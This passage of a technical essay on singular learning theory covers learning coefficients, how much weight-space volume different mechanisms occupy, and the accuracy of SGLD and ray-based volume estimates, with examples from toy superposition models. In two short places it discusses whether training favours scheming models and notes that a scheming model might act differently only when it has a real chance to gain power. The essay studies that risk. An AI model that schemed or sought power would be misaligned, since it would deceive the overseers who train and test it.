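Higher-order freedom can also come from redundancy. For the noisy Turing machines introduced earlier, Murfet and Troiani derived a Hessian much like Hebbar's, with gradients replaced by counts of how often an error in one entry of the program changes the output. If the machine corrects errors as it runs, many low-order terms in the loss vanish, which bounds λ from above. For example, if changing any output takes at least two simultaneous errors, the excess loss grows no faster than the fourth power of the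 distance from the solution, so λ is at most d/4 in d dimensions, compared with d/2 for a quadratic bowl.

A mechanism can therefore occupy more volume by tolerating errors as well as by doing less. A program with error correction may be longer than one without it and still have a lower learning coefficient.

### Two short circuits or one long one

The AI researcher Quintin Pope applies the same reasoning to the number and arrangement of steps in a computation. Each extra step constrains the weights because they have to implement it. Pope also claims that two short circuits running in parallel have more possible weight settings than one circuit twice as long, even if both solutions constrain equally many weights. The two short circuits can move to earlier or later layers independently of each other, while the steps of the long circuit have to stay in order. Pope uses this to argue against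 the idea that training favors scheming, since scheming involves additional reasoning. However, a schemer's final goal might be free to vary.

Two short circuits can be arranged across a network's layers in more ways than one long circuit with the same total number of steps. Suppose a network has eight layers and skip connections, which let any layer read the results of all earlier ones. A circuit of four successive steps can occupy the layers in 70 ways. Two circuits of two steps each can do so in 28 × 28 = 784 ways, about 11 times as many. This advantage doesn't grow with the amount of data. Even with 100 layers, two circuits of 20 steps each have about 2 × 10¹³ times as many arrangements as one circuit of 40, which adds 31 to the log odds. At a trillion examples, if the two circuits constrained three more weights than the single circuit, that would more than cancel the advantage.

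But the circuits may constrain different numbers of weights. Suppose each step uses one unit, and each unit has one weight from the input, one to the output and one from every used unit in an earlier layer. Each of these weights must have a particular value, which is zero where the circuit needs no connection. The long circuit has one unit in each of four layers, so it has 4 input weights, 4 output weights and 6 weights between units, for a total of 14. The short circuits can share the same two layers, with only 4 weights between units and a total of 12. If each weight has its own effect on the output, λ is 7 for the long circuit and 6 for the short ones, so at equal loss the short ones gain a factor of n over the long one.

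This supports Pope's conclusion but for a different reason. Moving the short circuits to different layers raises the count back to 13 or 14, so with enough data, being able to share layers matters more than being free to move.

The result also depends on the architecture. In a four-layer network without skip connections, each layer takes input only from the one before it. The long circuit then constrains 5 weights: one from the input, three between units and one to the output. The two short circuits constrain at least 8, even if passing their results through the remaining layers constrains no additional weights. The long circuit therefore has the larger volume in this network.

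Transformers have skip connections, and there is some evidence that their computations are shallow. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) intervened on pretrained language models and found that the second half of the layers does not build further on intermediate results from earlier layers, and that more complex inputs did not lead to deeper processing. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) ran layers 17 to 27 of a 32-layer model in parallel, which cut its depth to 23 and raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 3.1 points. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar underuse of depth across model sizes, training regimes and levels of task difficulty.

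An advantage for short parallel circuits would produce findings like these, but the findings don't show that volume causes the advantage. Gradient descent might instead learn shallow computations sooner. Isolating the effect of volume would require comparing a deep and a shallow circuit that reach the same loss in the same network, which these experiments did not do.

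## Can one mechanism's region be separated from another's?

To compare the volumes of two circuits in the same network, we have to decide which weight settings belong to each. The volume law describes the neighbourhood of a solution. If both circuits minimize the training loss, the loss alone may not show where one neighbourhood ends and the other begins.

### Two mechanisms that touch

Consider a network of two tanh units that has to output tanh(x):

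f(x) = a₁ · tanh(w₁x) + a₂ · tanh(w₂x)

In one solution, the first unit computes the whole function (a₁ = w₁ = 1) and the second is idle because a₂ = 0. In another, both units have an incoming weight of 1 and each compute part of the function, with outgoing weights that add up to 1. The two solutions compute exactly the same function but differ in λ. A used unit adds 1 to λ, an idle one 1/2 and a copy 1/4, so λ is 3/2 for the solution with an idle unit and 5/4 for the shared one. At n = 10,000, this gap of 1/4 favors the shared solution by 10 to 1, ignoring constants.

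The two solutions are also connected. While the second unit is idle, we can move its incoming weight to 1 without changing the output. The units then have equal activations, so we can shift outgoing weight gradually from the first to the second. The loss stays at zero throughout, although the mechanism and λ both change.

### Borders based on distance or outputs

The simplest way to mark off a region is to take a small ball around a trained network's weights. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the usual definition, a closed ball in which no weights have a lower loss than those at the centre. If the ball is small enough, λ doesn't depend on its radius, but it's hard to know how small it has to be. Suppose the second tanh unit is idle and its incoming weight is 0.9. A ball of radius 0.05 contains only solutions with that unit idle, so λ = 3/2.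 A ball of radius 0.2 also contains shared solutions, and λ falls to 5/4.

In practice the ball's border is often soft. Wang and Murfet, for example, use a penalty that grows with the squared distance from the trained weights, and its strength must also be chosen. With a hard or soft border, the ball includes nearby low-loss networks whatever their mechanism, and misses networks farther away that have the same mechanism as the trained one.

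Scherlis and Belrose base the border on outputs instead. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average extra loss from using one network's predictions when another network's probabilities are the correct ones. A KL neighbourhood contains the networks whose divergence from the trained network is below a threshold (0.01 in the Pythia 31M estimate). This method needs inputs but no correct answers, and it works even if training stopped before reaching a minimum. It is also stricter than a limit on the loss, because it can exclude a network that fits the data equally well but makes different mistakes.

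Scherlis and Belrose also require that the straight line from the trained network to any other network in the neighbourhood stay below the threshold. This makes the volume easier to measure but leaves out curved parts of the region. In the earlier network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but halfway between them the product is about 3 instead of 1. A narrow neighbourhood of one setting therefore excludes the other.

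A KL neighbourhood can't separate mechanisms with identical outputs, such as the idle and shared solutions above. The neighbourhood also depends on the choice of inputs. In a dataset of digit images, Scherlis and Belrose found several pixels that were never used. The weights attached to those pixels can take any value without moving the network out of the neighbourhood, even though they could matter for other images.

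### Borders based on behaviour or circuits

Another option is to test networks on inputs outside the training distribution. The question-forming transformers described earlier split into two groups on sentences that were absent from training. The region for one rule could then be all the low-loss weights that follow that rule on those sentences. This definition includes networks far away in weight space that a ball would miss, but it separates mechanisms only if they behave differently on the test inputs. For a scheming model, such inputs might be situations in which it has a real chance to gain power, which developers may be unable to reproduce.

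The most direct way to draw a border between mechanisms is to base it on the circuit itself. Lžičař specifies which changes leave a mechanism intact and counts only those, which gives coefficients of 147 for the table and 3 for the shared rule in clock arithmetic. But the predictions available to an exactly shared rule form a 6-dimensional surface in a 294-dimensional space, which has zero volume. The two coefficients therefore don't give the odds between rivals inside one flexible network. The table and the rule could be compared as two separate models, each with its own prior. The rule has volume in the larger network only if its region includes approximately shared rules, and someone has to decide how approximate they may be.

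Separating the regions also requires knowing which changes preserve a circuit. Lžičař tested this with Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights, so he knew the circuits in advance. The programs checked whether the previous symbol was "a" and the current one "b". For each of four intermediate steps, he removed the pair of internal directions that the compiler used and recorded how the outputs changed. He then tried to reproduce this change on other sequences by adjusting the strength of each direction in a candidate pair.

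The true pair reproduced the change almost exactly. Pairs from other roles had a relative error of at least 0.67, although the best of 500 random pairs had errors of only 0.009 to 0.058. When Lžičař also allowed the two directions in a pair to mix, the test no longer singled out the true pair in three of the four steps. A boundary based on the circuit therefore depends on which interventions one allows, and this test required knowing the circuit in advance.

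### Low-loss paths

Different mechanisms might occupy separate valleys of the loss. The usual test measures the loss along the straight line between the weights of two trained networks. *BUMP* (2026) defines the loss barrier as the highest loss on this line minus the average loss at its ends. Independently trained networks often have a large barrier between them. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compared 1,225 pairs of models that were each about 99% accurate on a task from number theory. Accuracy fell to 44% on average at the worst point on each line, and no pair was linearly connected.

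However, *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) cites evidence that a curved path of low error can link nearly any two solutions. In *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Dold, Kobialka and Palm (2025) also point to evidence that no barrier remains if the path is flexible enough.

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) asked whether low-loss paths also join networks that rely on different properties of the input, such as an object's shape or its background. According to the survey *Deep Model Fusion* (2023), curved low-loss paths join such networks, but straight ones do not. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) built paths between independently trained networks. For ResNet18, an image-recognition network, test loss rose along the path although training loss stayed low. A connected set of networks that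 fit the training data can therefore contain networks that generalize differently.

A low-loss path can still rise slightly above the minimum loss, and with enough data even a small rise can separate the regions it connects. Suppose the loss along a path peaks at 0.001 above its value at the ends, and the prior is equally dense along the path. With 1,000 examples, the posterior density at the peak is 37% of the density at the ends. With a million examples, it is smaller than at the ends by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰. The same two regions can therefore be joined at one dataset size and separate at another. More data never separates the two tanh solutions this way, because the path between them has exactly zero excess loss.

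### Copies of the same network

Swapping two hidden units together with all their weights leaves the network's function and mechanism unchanged. In a layer of 100 distinct tanh units, reordering the units and flipping the signs of their weights gives about 10¹⁸⁸ equivalent parameter settings. A small ball around a trained network's parameters normally contains just one of them.

If two mechanisms have equally many copies, and the prior treats all units alike, the number of copies cancels from the odds. If one of them leaves units idle, it has fewer distinct copies, but each has a larger volume, as described earlier. An idle unit also connects the copies. As in the two-unit network, we can transfer a used unit's contribution to an idle one, so that the first becomes idle. Repeating this can reorder all the other units without increasing the loss. The number of separate regions is therefore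 a poor guide to a mechanism's total volume.

Researchers often try to remove these copies by reordering the units of one network to match another. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) recounts a conjecture that, after a suitable reordering, a straight low-loss path connects most pairs of solutions found by SGD. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* reports loss barriers near zero after alignment for ResNets, a type of image network. Alignment worked better in wider networks and worse in deeper ones.

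A straight path after alignment suggests that two networks are near copies, but doesn't prove it. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* describes very wide networks that connect without any alignment, apparently because averaging their weights gives a network that behaves like an ensemble of the two. Networks with different mechanisms might connect in the same way.

Other symmetries are continuous. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes rotations of internal activations that don't change the function of a transformer that uses RMSNorm, a common normalization step. In the interview with Filan, Murfet calls symmetries that come with the architecture "boring". A ranking depends on freedom that differs from one solution to another.

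*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) makes this precise for networks whose nonlinear step is a polynomial. If all the weight settings that give a function are well behaved, the learning coefficient λ is half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the symmetries, so all mechanisms for that function have the same λ. λ is lower at settings where changes to the weights beyond those symmetries also have no first-order effect.

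### Programs with the same outputs

*Programs as Singularities*, by Murfet and Troiani, relates the geometry around a solution to the structure of a program. In their noisy Turing machines, each coordinate is the probability of misreading one entry of the program in a particular way. Near a correct program, the loss rises only if misreadings change the output.

The geometry reflects some of a program's structure. Suppose a program sorts its inputs into two kinds and handles each kind with separate instructions. A misreading in one branch doesn't affect inputs handled by the other, so the second derivatives that mix the two branches are zero. The learning coefficient λ reduces this geometry to one number, so programs with different structures can have the same λ.

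Murfet and Troiani compare two machines that check whether a string contains the letter A. One moves right past each B and stops at the first A. The other erases letters as it goes and moves left once it has found an A. Both machines have the same curvature along the coordinate for one misreading, which can stop the machine from accepting when it finds an A. If only that coordinate can vary, λ = 1/2 for both. Murfet and Troiani also calculated the first machine's curvature in all 30 dimensions and found that only four independent directions are curved. Ranking the two machines would require λ over the whole space for both, including the effects of higher-order terms.

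The earlier upper bound on λ for a program that corrects any single error, d/4, applies only if some entries are protected from errors. If every entry can be misread, the last step can write the wrong answer, and no later step can repair it. When some entries are protected, d counts only the kinds of error that remain possible. The bound doesn't establish that error correction lowers λ over the whole space.

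Murfet and Troiani's broader hypothesis, structural Bayesianism, is that a model's internal structure shapes the posterior around it. If so, the posterior could prefer one of two algorithms that have the same outputs. The argument for extending this to neural networks is that a small change to a weight is also a small change to the algorithm, so how the loss changes in response reflects how the algorithm's parts work together.

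However, Murfet and Troiani designed their continuous space of programs so that structure and geometry would be closely related, and they expect that most other ways of constructing such a space would not have this property. Even in their space, the geometry depends on the machine that runs the program. If that machine looks up the result of part of a program instead of computing it, the structure of that part has no effect on the geometry. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the hypothesis holds for neural networks.

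A follow-up paper, *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026), connects λ to description length. The Solomonoff distribution gives each string the probability that a random program prints it, so strings with short programs are more probable. Troiani and Murfet constructed a single program that draws weights from a model's prior with increasing precision and samples data from the model. The resulting code length for n examples is at most n times the lowest loss plus λ log n, apart from smaller terms and a constant for describing the model. This λ is for the whole model, so the bound doesn't separate its mechanisms.

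### Measuring part of a network

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) looked for such a relation in a trained language model, a two-layer transformer made of attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text. Their refined coefficient restricts the measurement by freezing all the weights outside a chosen component, by measuring the loss on different data, or both.

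Grouping the heads by how their coefficients changed during training produced groups that matched the heads' roles. In the second layer, heads that followed simple rules tended to have lower coefficients than heads that memorized many common sequences of words or symbols. Two heads that both continued repeated patterns had almost equal coefficients on general text, but one had a higher coefficient on computer code. Removing that head harmed predictions of patterns with punctuation and special characters more than removing the other did.

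This isolates a component, but not necessarily a mechanism, because a mechanism can span several heads and one head can be part of several mechanisms. Wang and colleagues found signs of a circuit for nested brackets that spans both layers. To check that its heads worked together, they also had to remove heads and alter the signals passing between them.

We also can't add up the coefficients of a mechanism's components to get the coefficient of the whole. If the excess loss is (ab − 1)² and both weights are 1, freezing either one gives the other a coefficient of 1/2. These sum to 1, but the two weights together have λ = 1/2. If the excess loss is a²b² and both weights are zero, freezing either one leaves the other free, so both refined coefficients are zero, although the two weights together again have λ = 1/2. Changing the data raises a separate problem. The coefficient is defined at weights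 that minimize the loss, and weights trained on general text may not minimize the loss on code.

More recent work uses susceptibilities, which measure how a component's average excess loss near a trained network responds to a small shift in the data. In a language model with 3 million weights, a pattern in these responses linked repeated text to the group of heads that continue it. Wang and Murfet sped up or delayed the formation of this circuit by reweighting the training data along that pattern, and used a related method to steer training between two bracket-matching algorithms. Susceptibilities can therefore help identify a mechanism that spans several components. But they average only over weights near one trained network, so they don't measure the total volume of weights that implement the mechanism.

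## How are learning coefficients and volumes estimated, and how large are the errors?

The standard method for estimating a trained network's learning coefficient comes from Lau and colleagues. It moves the weights randomly near the trained solution and measures the average rise in loss.

### From average loss to learning coefficient

Suppose we draw weights from the posterior around a solution w*, but replace n in the exponent by nβ, where β is a number below 1 that weakens the influence of the data. If m = 1, the volume law makes the probability density of an excess loss ε proportional to

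ε^(λ−1) · exp(−nβε)

The mean of this distribution is λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ therefore gives an estimate of λ:

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L(w) over the samples − L(w*))

For a single weight with excess loss w², 1,000 examples and β = 1/log 1,000, nβ is about 145. The samples have an average excess loss of 0.00345, and multiplying this by nβ gives 1/2, the correct learning coefficient.

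To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient descent. Starting from the trained weights, each step changes w by

(η/2) · [−nβ · ∇L(w) + γ · (w* − w)] + noise of variance η

Here η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples. The term with γ pulls the weights back toward w*. After many steps, one discards the early samples, averages the loss over the rest, subtracts the starting loss and multiplies by nβ. Each sample takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training.

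### Temperature and localization

β is called the inverse temperature. Lau and colleagues set it to 1/log n, following Watanabe. The average of n · L(w) is then n · L(w*) + λ log n, which matches the two leading terms of the free energy. With a million examples, β is 0.072, so the samples spread as widely as they would in an ordinary posterior from 72,000 examples.

This spread causes error because λ is defined in the limit of zero excess loss, while the samples have excess losses of around λ/(nβ). If λ is 1,000 and n is 60,000, that is 0.18 nats per example (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). For the earlier loss 0.01w² + w⁴, λ is 1/2, but even with perfect sampling the estimate would be about 0.30 with 10,000 examples and 0.44 with a million.

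The localization strength γ replaces the hard border of a ball around w*. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the method still measures the local learning coefficient for suitable γ. If γ is too small, the sampler can leave for a neighbouring region. In the two-unit tanh network, for example, it could move from the solution with an idle unit to the shared solutions, which have a lower λ.

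If γ is too large, the pull toward w* overwhelms the data. A direction in which the loss has curvature h should add 1/2 to λ, but with the pull it adds only

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

Directions with nβh far below γ therefore contribute almost nothing to the estimate. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* varied only the sampler's settings on one trained model and found a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate. The formula could explain this if the network's curvatures span many scales, because each increase in γ would then remove more directions. Estimates are therefore comparable only if they use the same sampler settings.

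### Step size and chain length

If the step size η is too large, the sampled weights spread too widely. In a direction with total stiffness p = nβh + γ, SGLD inflates the variance by a factor of 1/(1 − ηp/4). At ηp = 1, that direction's contribution to the estimate is 33% too large, and at ηp = 4 the sampler diverges, so the direction with the largest p limits the step size.

Shallow directions then take a long time to explore. With step size η, the sampler needs about 1/(ηp) steps to spread most of the way along a direction of stiffness p. If stiffness varies by a factor of 100,000 across the network, and we accept an 11% error in the steepest direction, the shallowest direction needs about 250,000 steps. If the chain of samples stops much earlier, the estimate is too low.

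Lau and colleagues recommend running the chain until the loss stops rising, and they warn that even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is significantly too low. SGLD accepts every step, whereas the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) accepts or rejects each step according to its numerical error. To check the step size, they calculate the probability that MALA would have accepted each SGLD step, and they aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A much lower average indicates that the steps are too large.

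Estimates of λ can be negative, although λ itself cannot. This happens if training has not reached a minimum, or if the sampler reaches weights with a lower loss than the starting point. Smaller steps, shorter chains and a larger γ make this less likely but also reduce how much the sampler explores. In experiments on ResNet18, Lau and colleagues removed the rare negative and divergent runs by hand.

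Researchers often choose the sampling settings separately for each experiment. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists five experiments with step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 and chains of 400 to 2,000 steps. These settings were tuned for numerical stability, but a stable chain can still be too short. The loss function also matters, so *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) compares models trained under different settings by sampling them all with one fixed loss.

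### Tests on networks with known coefficients

The best test cases are deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by a series of matrices. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficients in 2024. For example, a network might have two 100-by-100 matrices, with 20,000 weights in total, whose product has rank 50, so it keeps 50 independent directions of the input and discards the other 50. The formula gives λ = 4,687.5 for this network, compared with 10,000 for a regular model of the same size.

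Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested the SGLD estimator on randomly generated deep linear networks. Lau and colleagues give these settings for their tests:

| Weights (approx.) | Hidden layers | Examples | SGLD steps | Step size | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
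| 100,000 | 2–10 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 54 |

The estimates followed the theoretical values across all these sizes, including when the starting weights came from SGD training instead of an exact solution. Some chains diverged because the experiments used one step size for many different networks.

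However, Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ of any solution, while the tests started from random solutions, whose λ can be higher. In the example with two matrices, λ is 4,687.5 if both matrices have rank 75, so that each discards the same number of directions. If the first matrix has full rank and only the second discards directions, λ is 5,000, although the network computes the same function. An estimate for the second network could therefore match the formula exactly and still be 6% too low.

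Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this problem by generating solutions whose own λ they could calculate. They compared five samplers, including plain SGLD and two versions with preconditioning, which adapts the step size to each weight and so allows larger steps in shallow directions. They tested the most degenerate solutions in networks of up to 100 million weights, but more typical solutions only up to about 10,000 weights, because the exact calculation became too slow.

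Every sampler had an average error close to zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. The two preconditioned samplers were accurate over a wider range and varied less from run to run. They also ordered pairs of networks correctly more often, and did so at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values, so ranking two solutions can be easier than measuring either one.

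The errors also depended on the kind of solution. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. The preconditioned samplers overestimated λ at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Since the most degenerate solutions have the lowest λ, both biases would tend to exaggerate the difference between a degenerate solution and a typical one. The solutions would still be ranked correctly, but the odds calculated from the difference would be too large.

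One of the preconditioned samplers, based on the optimizer RMSProp, has the further advantage that its failures are easy to notice. If the step size is too large, its estimates rise to many times the theoretical maximum of half the number of weights. On a small language model, it gave consistent estimates for individual attention heads throughout training, while plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values.

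No theory yet explains why these samplers work. Existing proofs that SGLD converges typically require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance in parameter space. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when N > 1.

Deep linear networks are also an easy test in two respects. First, their λ is always half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the solution set. In other networks λ can be lower than this, as with x²y⁴, so the benchmark leaves out degeneracy that depends on higher powers. Second, to keep the numbers manageable, Hitchcock and Hoogland built the weights from random factors that stretch no direction by more than 1.65. Such networks probably have fewer of the very shallow directions that slow a sampler.

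### Networks without known coefficients

For nonlinear networks of practical size, researchers can check only whether the estimates are consistent. Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with MALA on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The two samplers agreed at every dataset size from 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster. This suggests that small batches add little error, but both samplers used the same inverse temperature β, so an error from that choice would affect both.

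Furman and Lau also rescaled two adjacent layers of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same, as it should, but only with a preconditioner set by hand to match the rescaling. They consider the accuracy for nonlinear networks an open question that can't be answered until mathematicians derive more exact values.

Lau and colleagues estimated a λ of about 1,000 for a ReLU network with 1.9 million weights, trained to recognize handwritten digits. The estimate varied little over 80 training runs and is about 0.1% of the value for a regular model of that size. But they used γ = 100 and chains of only 400 steps with a step size of 0.00001. With these settings and 60,000 examples, a direction of curvature 0.02 would add only about 30% of the 1/2 it should add to λ, even at the end of the chain, whereas a direction of curvature 1 would add almost all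 of it. The true λ could therefore be considerably higher if the network has many shallow directions.

Urdshals and colleagues studied the largest models, estimating λ for the Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. As an independent check, they rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and looked for the fewest values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. A model with a larger low-loss region should tolerate coarser rounding. Over a large part of training, the required number of values rose linearly with the estimated λ, and the linear fit explained 98% of the variation.

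The fit is good evidence that the estimates track something real, but it can't confirm their size, because the line would fit equally well if every estimate were ten times too low. The match with theory is also loose. The theory predicts roughly (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, where d is the number of weights. At a tolerance of ε = 0.5 this is at most half a bit, too little to store even a weight's sign, so the terms the formula leaves out must be important. Urdshals and colleagues name the sensitivity to settings and a likely gap between estimated and true values as the main limitations.

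### Measuring volume along random rays

The learning coefficient leaves out the constant c in the volume law. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself, which includes c. The region they use is star-shaped, meaning that a network belongs to it if outputs stay close to the trained network's along the whole straight line from the trained weights to that network's weights.

They pick a random direction u in weight space and search for the distance r(u) at which the outputs have changed by the allowed amount. If every weight setting counts equally, the volume is

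(A/d) · average of r(u)^d

where d is the number of weights and A is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. To weight the volume by the initialization distribution, they add up that distribution's density along each ray instead.

This formula is exact when averaged over all directions, but a feasible number of random directions gives a result that is far too small. For example, suppose a region extends 1 along half of its axes and 0.01 along the other half. Almost every random direction has a component along many of the short axes, so it reaches the edge at a distance of about 0.014. A ball with the same volume as the region would have a radius of about 0.1, so the estimate is too small by a factor of 7 for every weight. With 31 million weights, the estimated volume is too small by 26 million orders of magnitude.

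The missing volume lies in rare directions that run almost entirely along the long axes, and no practical number of samples will include them. However, the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m is at most 1 in 10^m, so the estimate is in effect a lower bound, and a larger estimate is almost certainly more accurate.

Scherlis and Belrose improve the bound by preconditioning. They stretch the random directions toward those in which the outputs change slowly, then correct for having sampled these more often. If the region were a perfect ellipsoid and the stretching matched its shape, a single ray would give the exact volume. For large networks, they calculate the stretching from the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already keeps for each weight. In a small test network, this worked about as well as using each weight's curvature. Surprisingly, the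 full matrix of second derivatives barely helped.

Their estimate for Pythia 31M given earlier, a chance of about 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸) at a tolerance of 0.01 nats of KL divergence, used 1,000 rays. This chance is equivalent to 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 per weight, whereas computers usually store a weight in 32 bits or fewer. The figure can be higher because the code is based on the initialization distribution, so unusually large weights need more bits. A weight five standard deviations from the centre needs 18 bits for its distance alone. Underestimating the volume raises the figure further, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values.

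### Why the estimated volume shrinks so fast

When Scherlis and Belrose varied the allowed change in outputs, the estimated volume of Pythia 31M was roughly proportional to this tolerance raised to the power d/2, where d is the number of parameters. A regular model has the same exponent, which is about 15 million for this network. Estimated learning coefficients are usually far lower than d/2.

They suggest two reasons. First, they require similar outputs instead of a similar loss, which constrains more directions. Second, the initialization distribution limits how far flat directions extend. The first reason is plausible, but the second should have the opposite effect. If the distribution cuts off a flat direction at a fixed length, that length doesn't depend on the tolerance, so the direction adds nothing to the exponent.

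The ray method could also produce an exponent of d/2 by itself, where d is the number of weights. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, of which 500 are free and 500 have equal quadratic curvature. The true volume shrinks as ε^250. But a typical random ray has a component in the constrained directions, so its length is proportional to √ε. The method raises this length to the power 1,000, which gives ε^500, the result for a network with no free weights. Preconditioning can lengthen the rays, but they still shrink as √ε until they reach the limits of the initialization distribution. An observed exponent of d/2 is therefore weak evidence that a network has no degeneracy.

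SGLD could measure volume better. Scherlis and Belrose propose thermodynamic integration, which runs the sampler at a series of temperatures. The average excess loss at each temperature shows how quickly the log of the posterior sum Z changes with β, and adding up these changes gives the volume, including the constant c. This would be much slower than the ray method, but it could show how far the ray estimates fall short.

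### The smallest difference each method can resolve

Even a perfect sampler has random error. One independent SGLD sample estimates λ with a standard deviation of √λ, so averaging N independent samples reduces the error to √(λ/N). For λ = 1,000, a hundred independent samples leave an error of about 3. Successive steps of a chain are strongly correlated, so getting that many independent samples can take many thousands of steps.

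The finite dataset adds an error that longer chains can't remove. Lau and colleagues note that in singular models a random term can shift the estimate by roughly √(λ/(2 log n)). With λ = 1,000 and 60,000 examples, this is about 7, though two solutions measured on the same data may share part of the shift. A 1% bias from the sampler's settings would add another 10. At that dataset size, a difference of only 1 in λ changes the odds between two solutions by a factor of 60,000, so a difference large enough to decide between two mechanisms can be far too small to measure.

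Freezing most of the network reduces λ and therefore the random error, but the coefficients of separate parts don't add up to the coefficient of the whole network.

The ray method has a similar problem on a larger scale. At 39 bits per weight, a mechanism that constrains 1,000 more weights than its rival would reduce the volume of Pythia 31M by about 12,000 orders of magnitude. That is 0.003% of the total exponent, while the errors of the unpreconditioned method are millions of orders of magnitude. An unknown share of this error would cancel between similar networks. The method did give a smaller volume for a network deliberately trained to generalize badly, so it can detect some large differences.

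Both random errors of SGLD are much smaller in tiny networks. For the pentagon and hexagon solutions described earlier, with λ = 7 and λ = 8.5, a hundred independent samples would give each estimate an error of about 0.3. With 1,000 examples, the dataset could shift each estimate by a further 0.7 or 0.8. The gap of 1.5 between the two solutions would probably be visible on a single dataset, and averaging over several datasets would make it clear.

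## What was measured in toy models of superposition and in-context regression?

The odds formula is easiest to test in a network whose learning coefficients are known exactly and whose posterior is small enough to sample, such as the polygon network that Chen and colleagues studied. A later experiment with transformers meets neither condition, but its two competing solutions are recognizably different algorithms.

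### Six inputs in two dimensions

The polygon network compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. In each example, only one input, chosen at random, is nonzero, and its value is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Elhage and colleagues introduced networks of this kind in 2022 as toy models of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

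Each input has an arrow in the plane, given by two weights, and each output has a bias. If input i has the value x, output j is

ReLU(x · (Wⱼ · Wᵢ) + bⱼ)

where Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the arrows of the two inputs and Wⱼ · Wᵢ is their dot product, which is positive when they point in similar directions. Six arrows and six biases make 18 weights. The ideal network would output x in position i and zero everywhere else.

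This is possible with four inputs, because four arrows at right angles have no positive dot products. With five or six, some neighbouring arrows must be less than 90 degrees apart, so an input also triggers its neighbours' outputs. Negative biases suppress part of this interference. In the hexagon solution, an input of 1 produces about 1.13 at its own output and 0.25 at each neighbouring output.

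The pentagon solution leaves out one of the six inputs. Its five arrows are farther apart, which reduces the false output at each neighbour to 0.14, but the sixth output is always zero. The missing input accounts for 0.056 of the pentagon's total loss of 0.069. In a variant of the pentagon, a positive bias of 1/12 keeps the sixth output at the missing input's average value over all examples, which lowers the loss a little.

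| Solution | Loss | Exact λ | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Pentagon with one positive bias | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

The exact learning coefficient λ at each of these three solutions is half the number of constrained directions, because the loss rises quadratically in every direction that isn't free. Rotating all the arrows together changes no dot product, so every solution has at least one free direction. The hexagon has no others, so its λ is 17/2 = 8.5.

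The pentagon has three more free directions. Its sixth arrow can move in both dimensions as long as it stays short, and its sixth bias can take a range of negative values, because the sixth output stays at zero throughout. That leaves 14 constrained directions, so λ = 7. Turning the sixth arrow into a sixth corner constrains all three parameters, and each adds 1/2 to λ.

The positive bias also fixes three weights, but for a different reason. The sixth output is now on in every example, so any change to its bias affects the loss, and the sixth arrow must have length zero to keep the output constant. This solution therefore has the same λ as the hexagon, although the hexagon represents all six inputs and this solution represents five and outputs a constant for the sixth. So solutions with the same λ can differ in both mechanism and loss. With 1,000 examples, the loss gap alone favours the hexagon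 by about 900 to 1.

The estimates in the table come from SGLD with a step size chosen separately for each group of solutions. They are between 6% and 17% too high. The pentagon's estimate is correctly the lowest, but the estimates for the other two solutions differ by 0.9 even though their true coefficients are equal. That gap is within the spread between sampling chains, which had standard deviations of 1.3 and 0.6 for these two.

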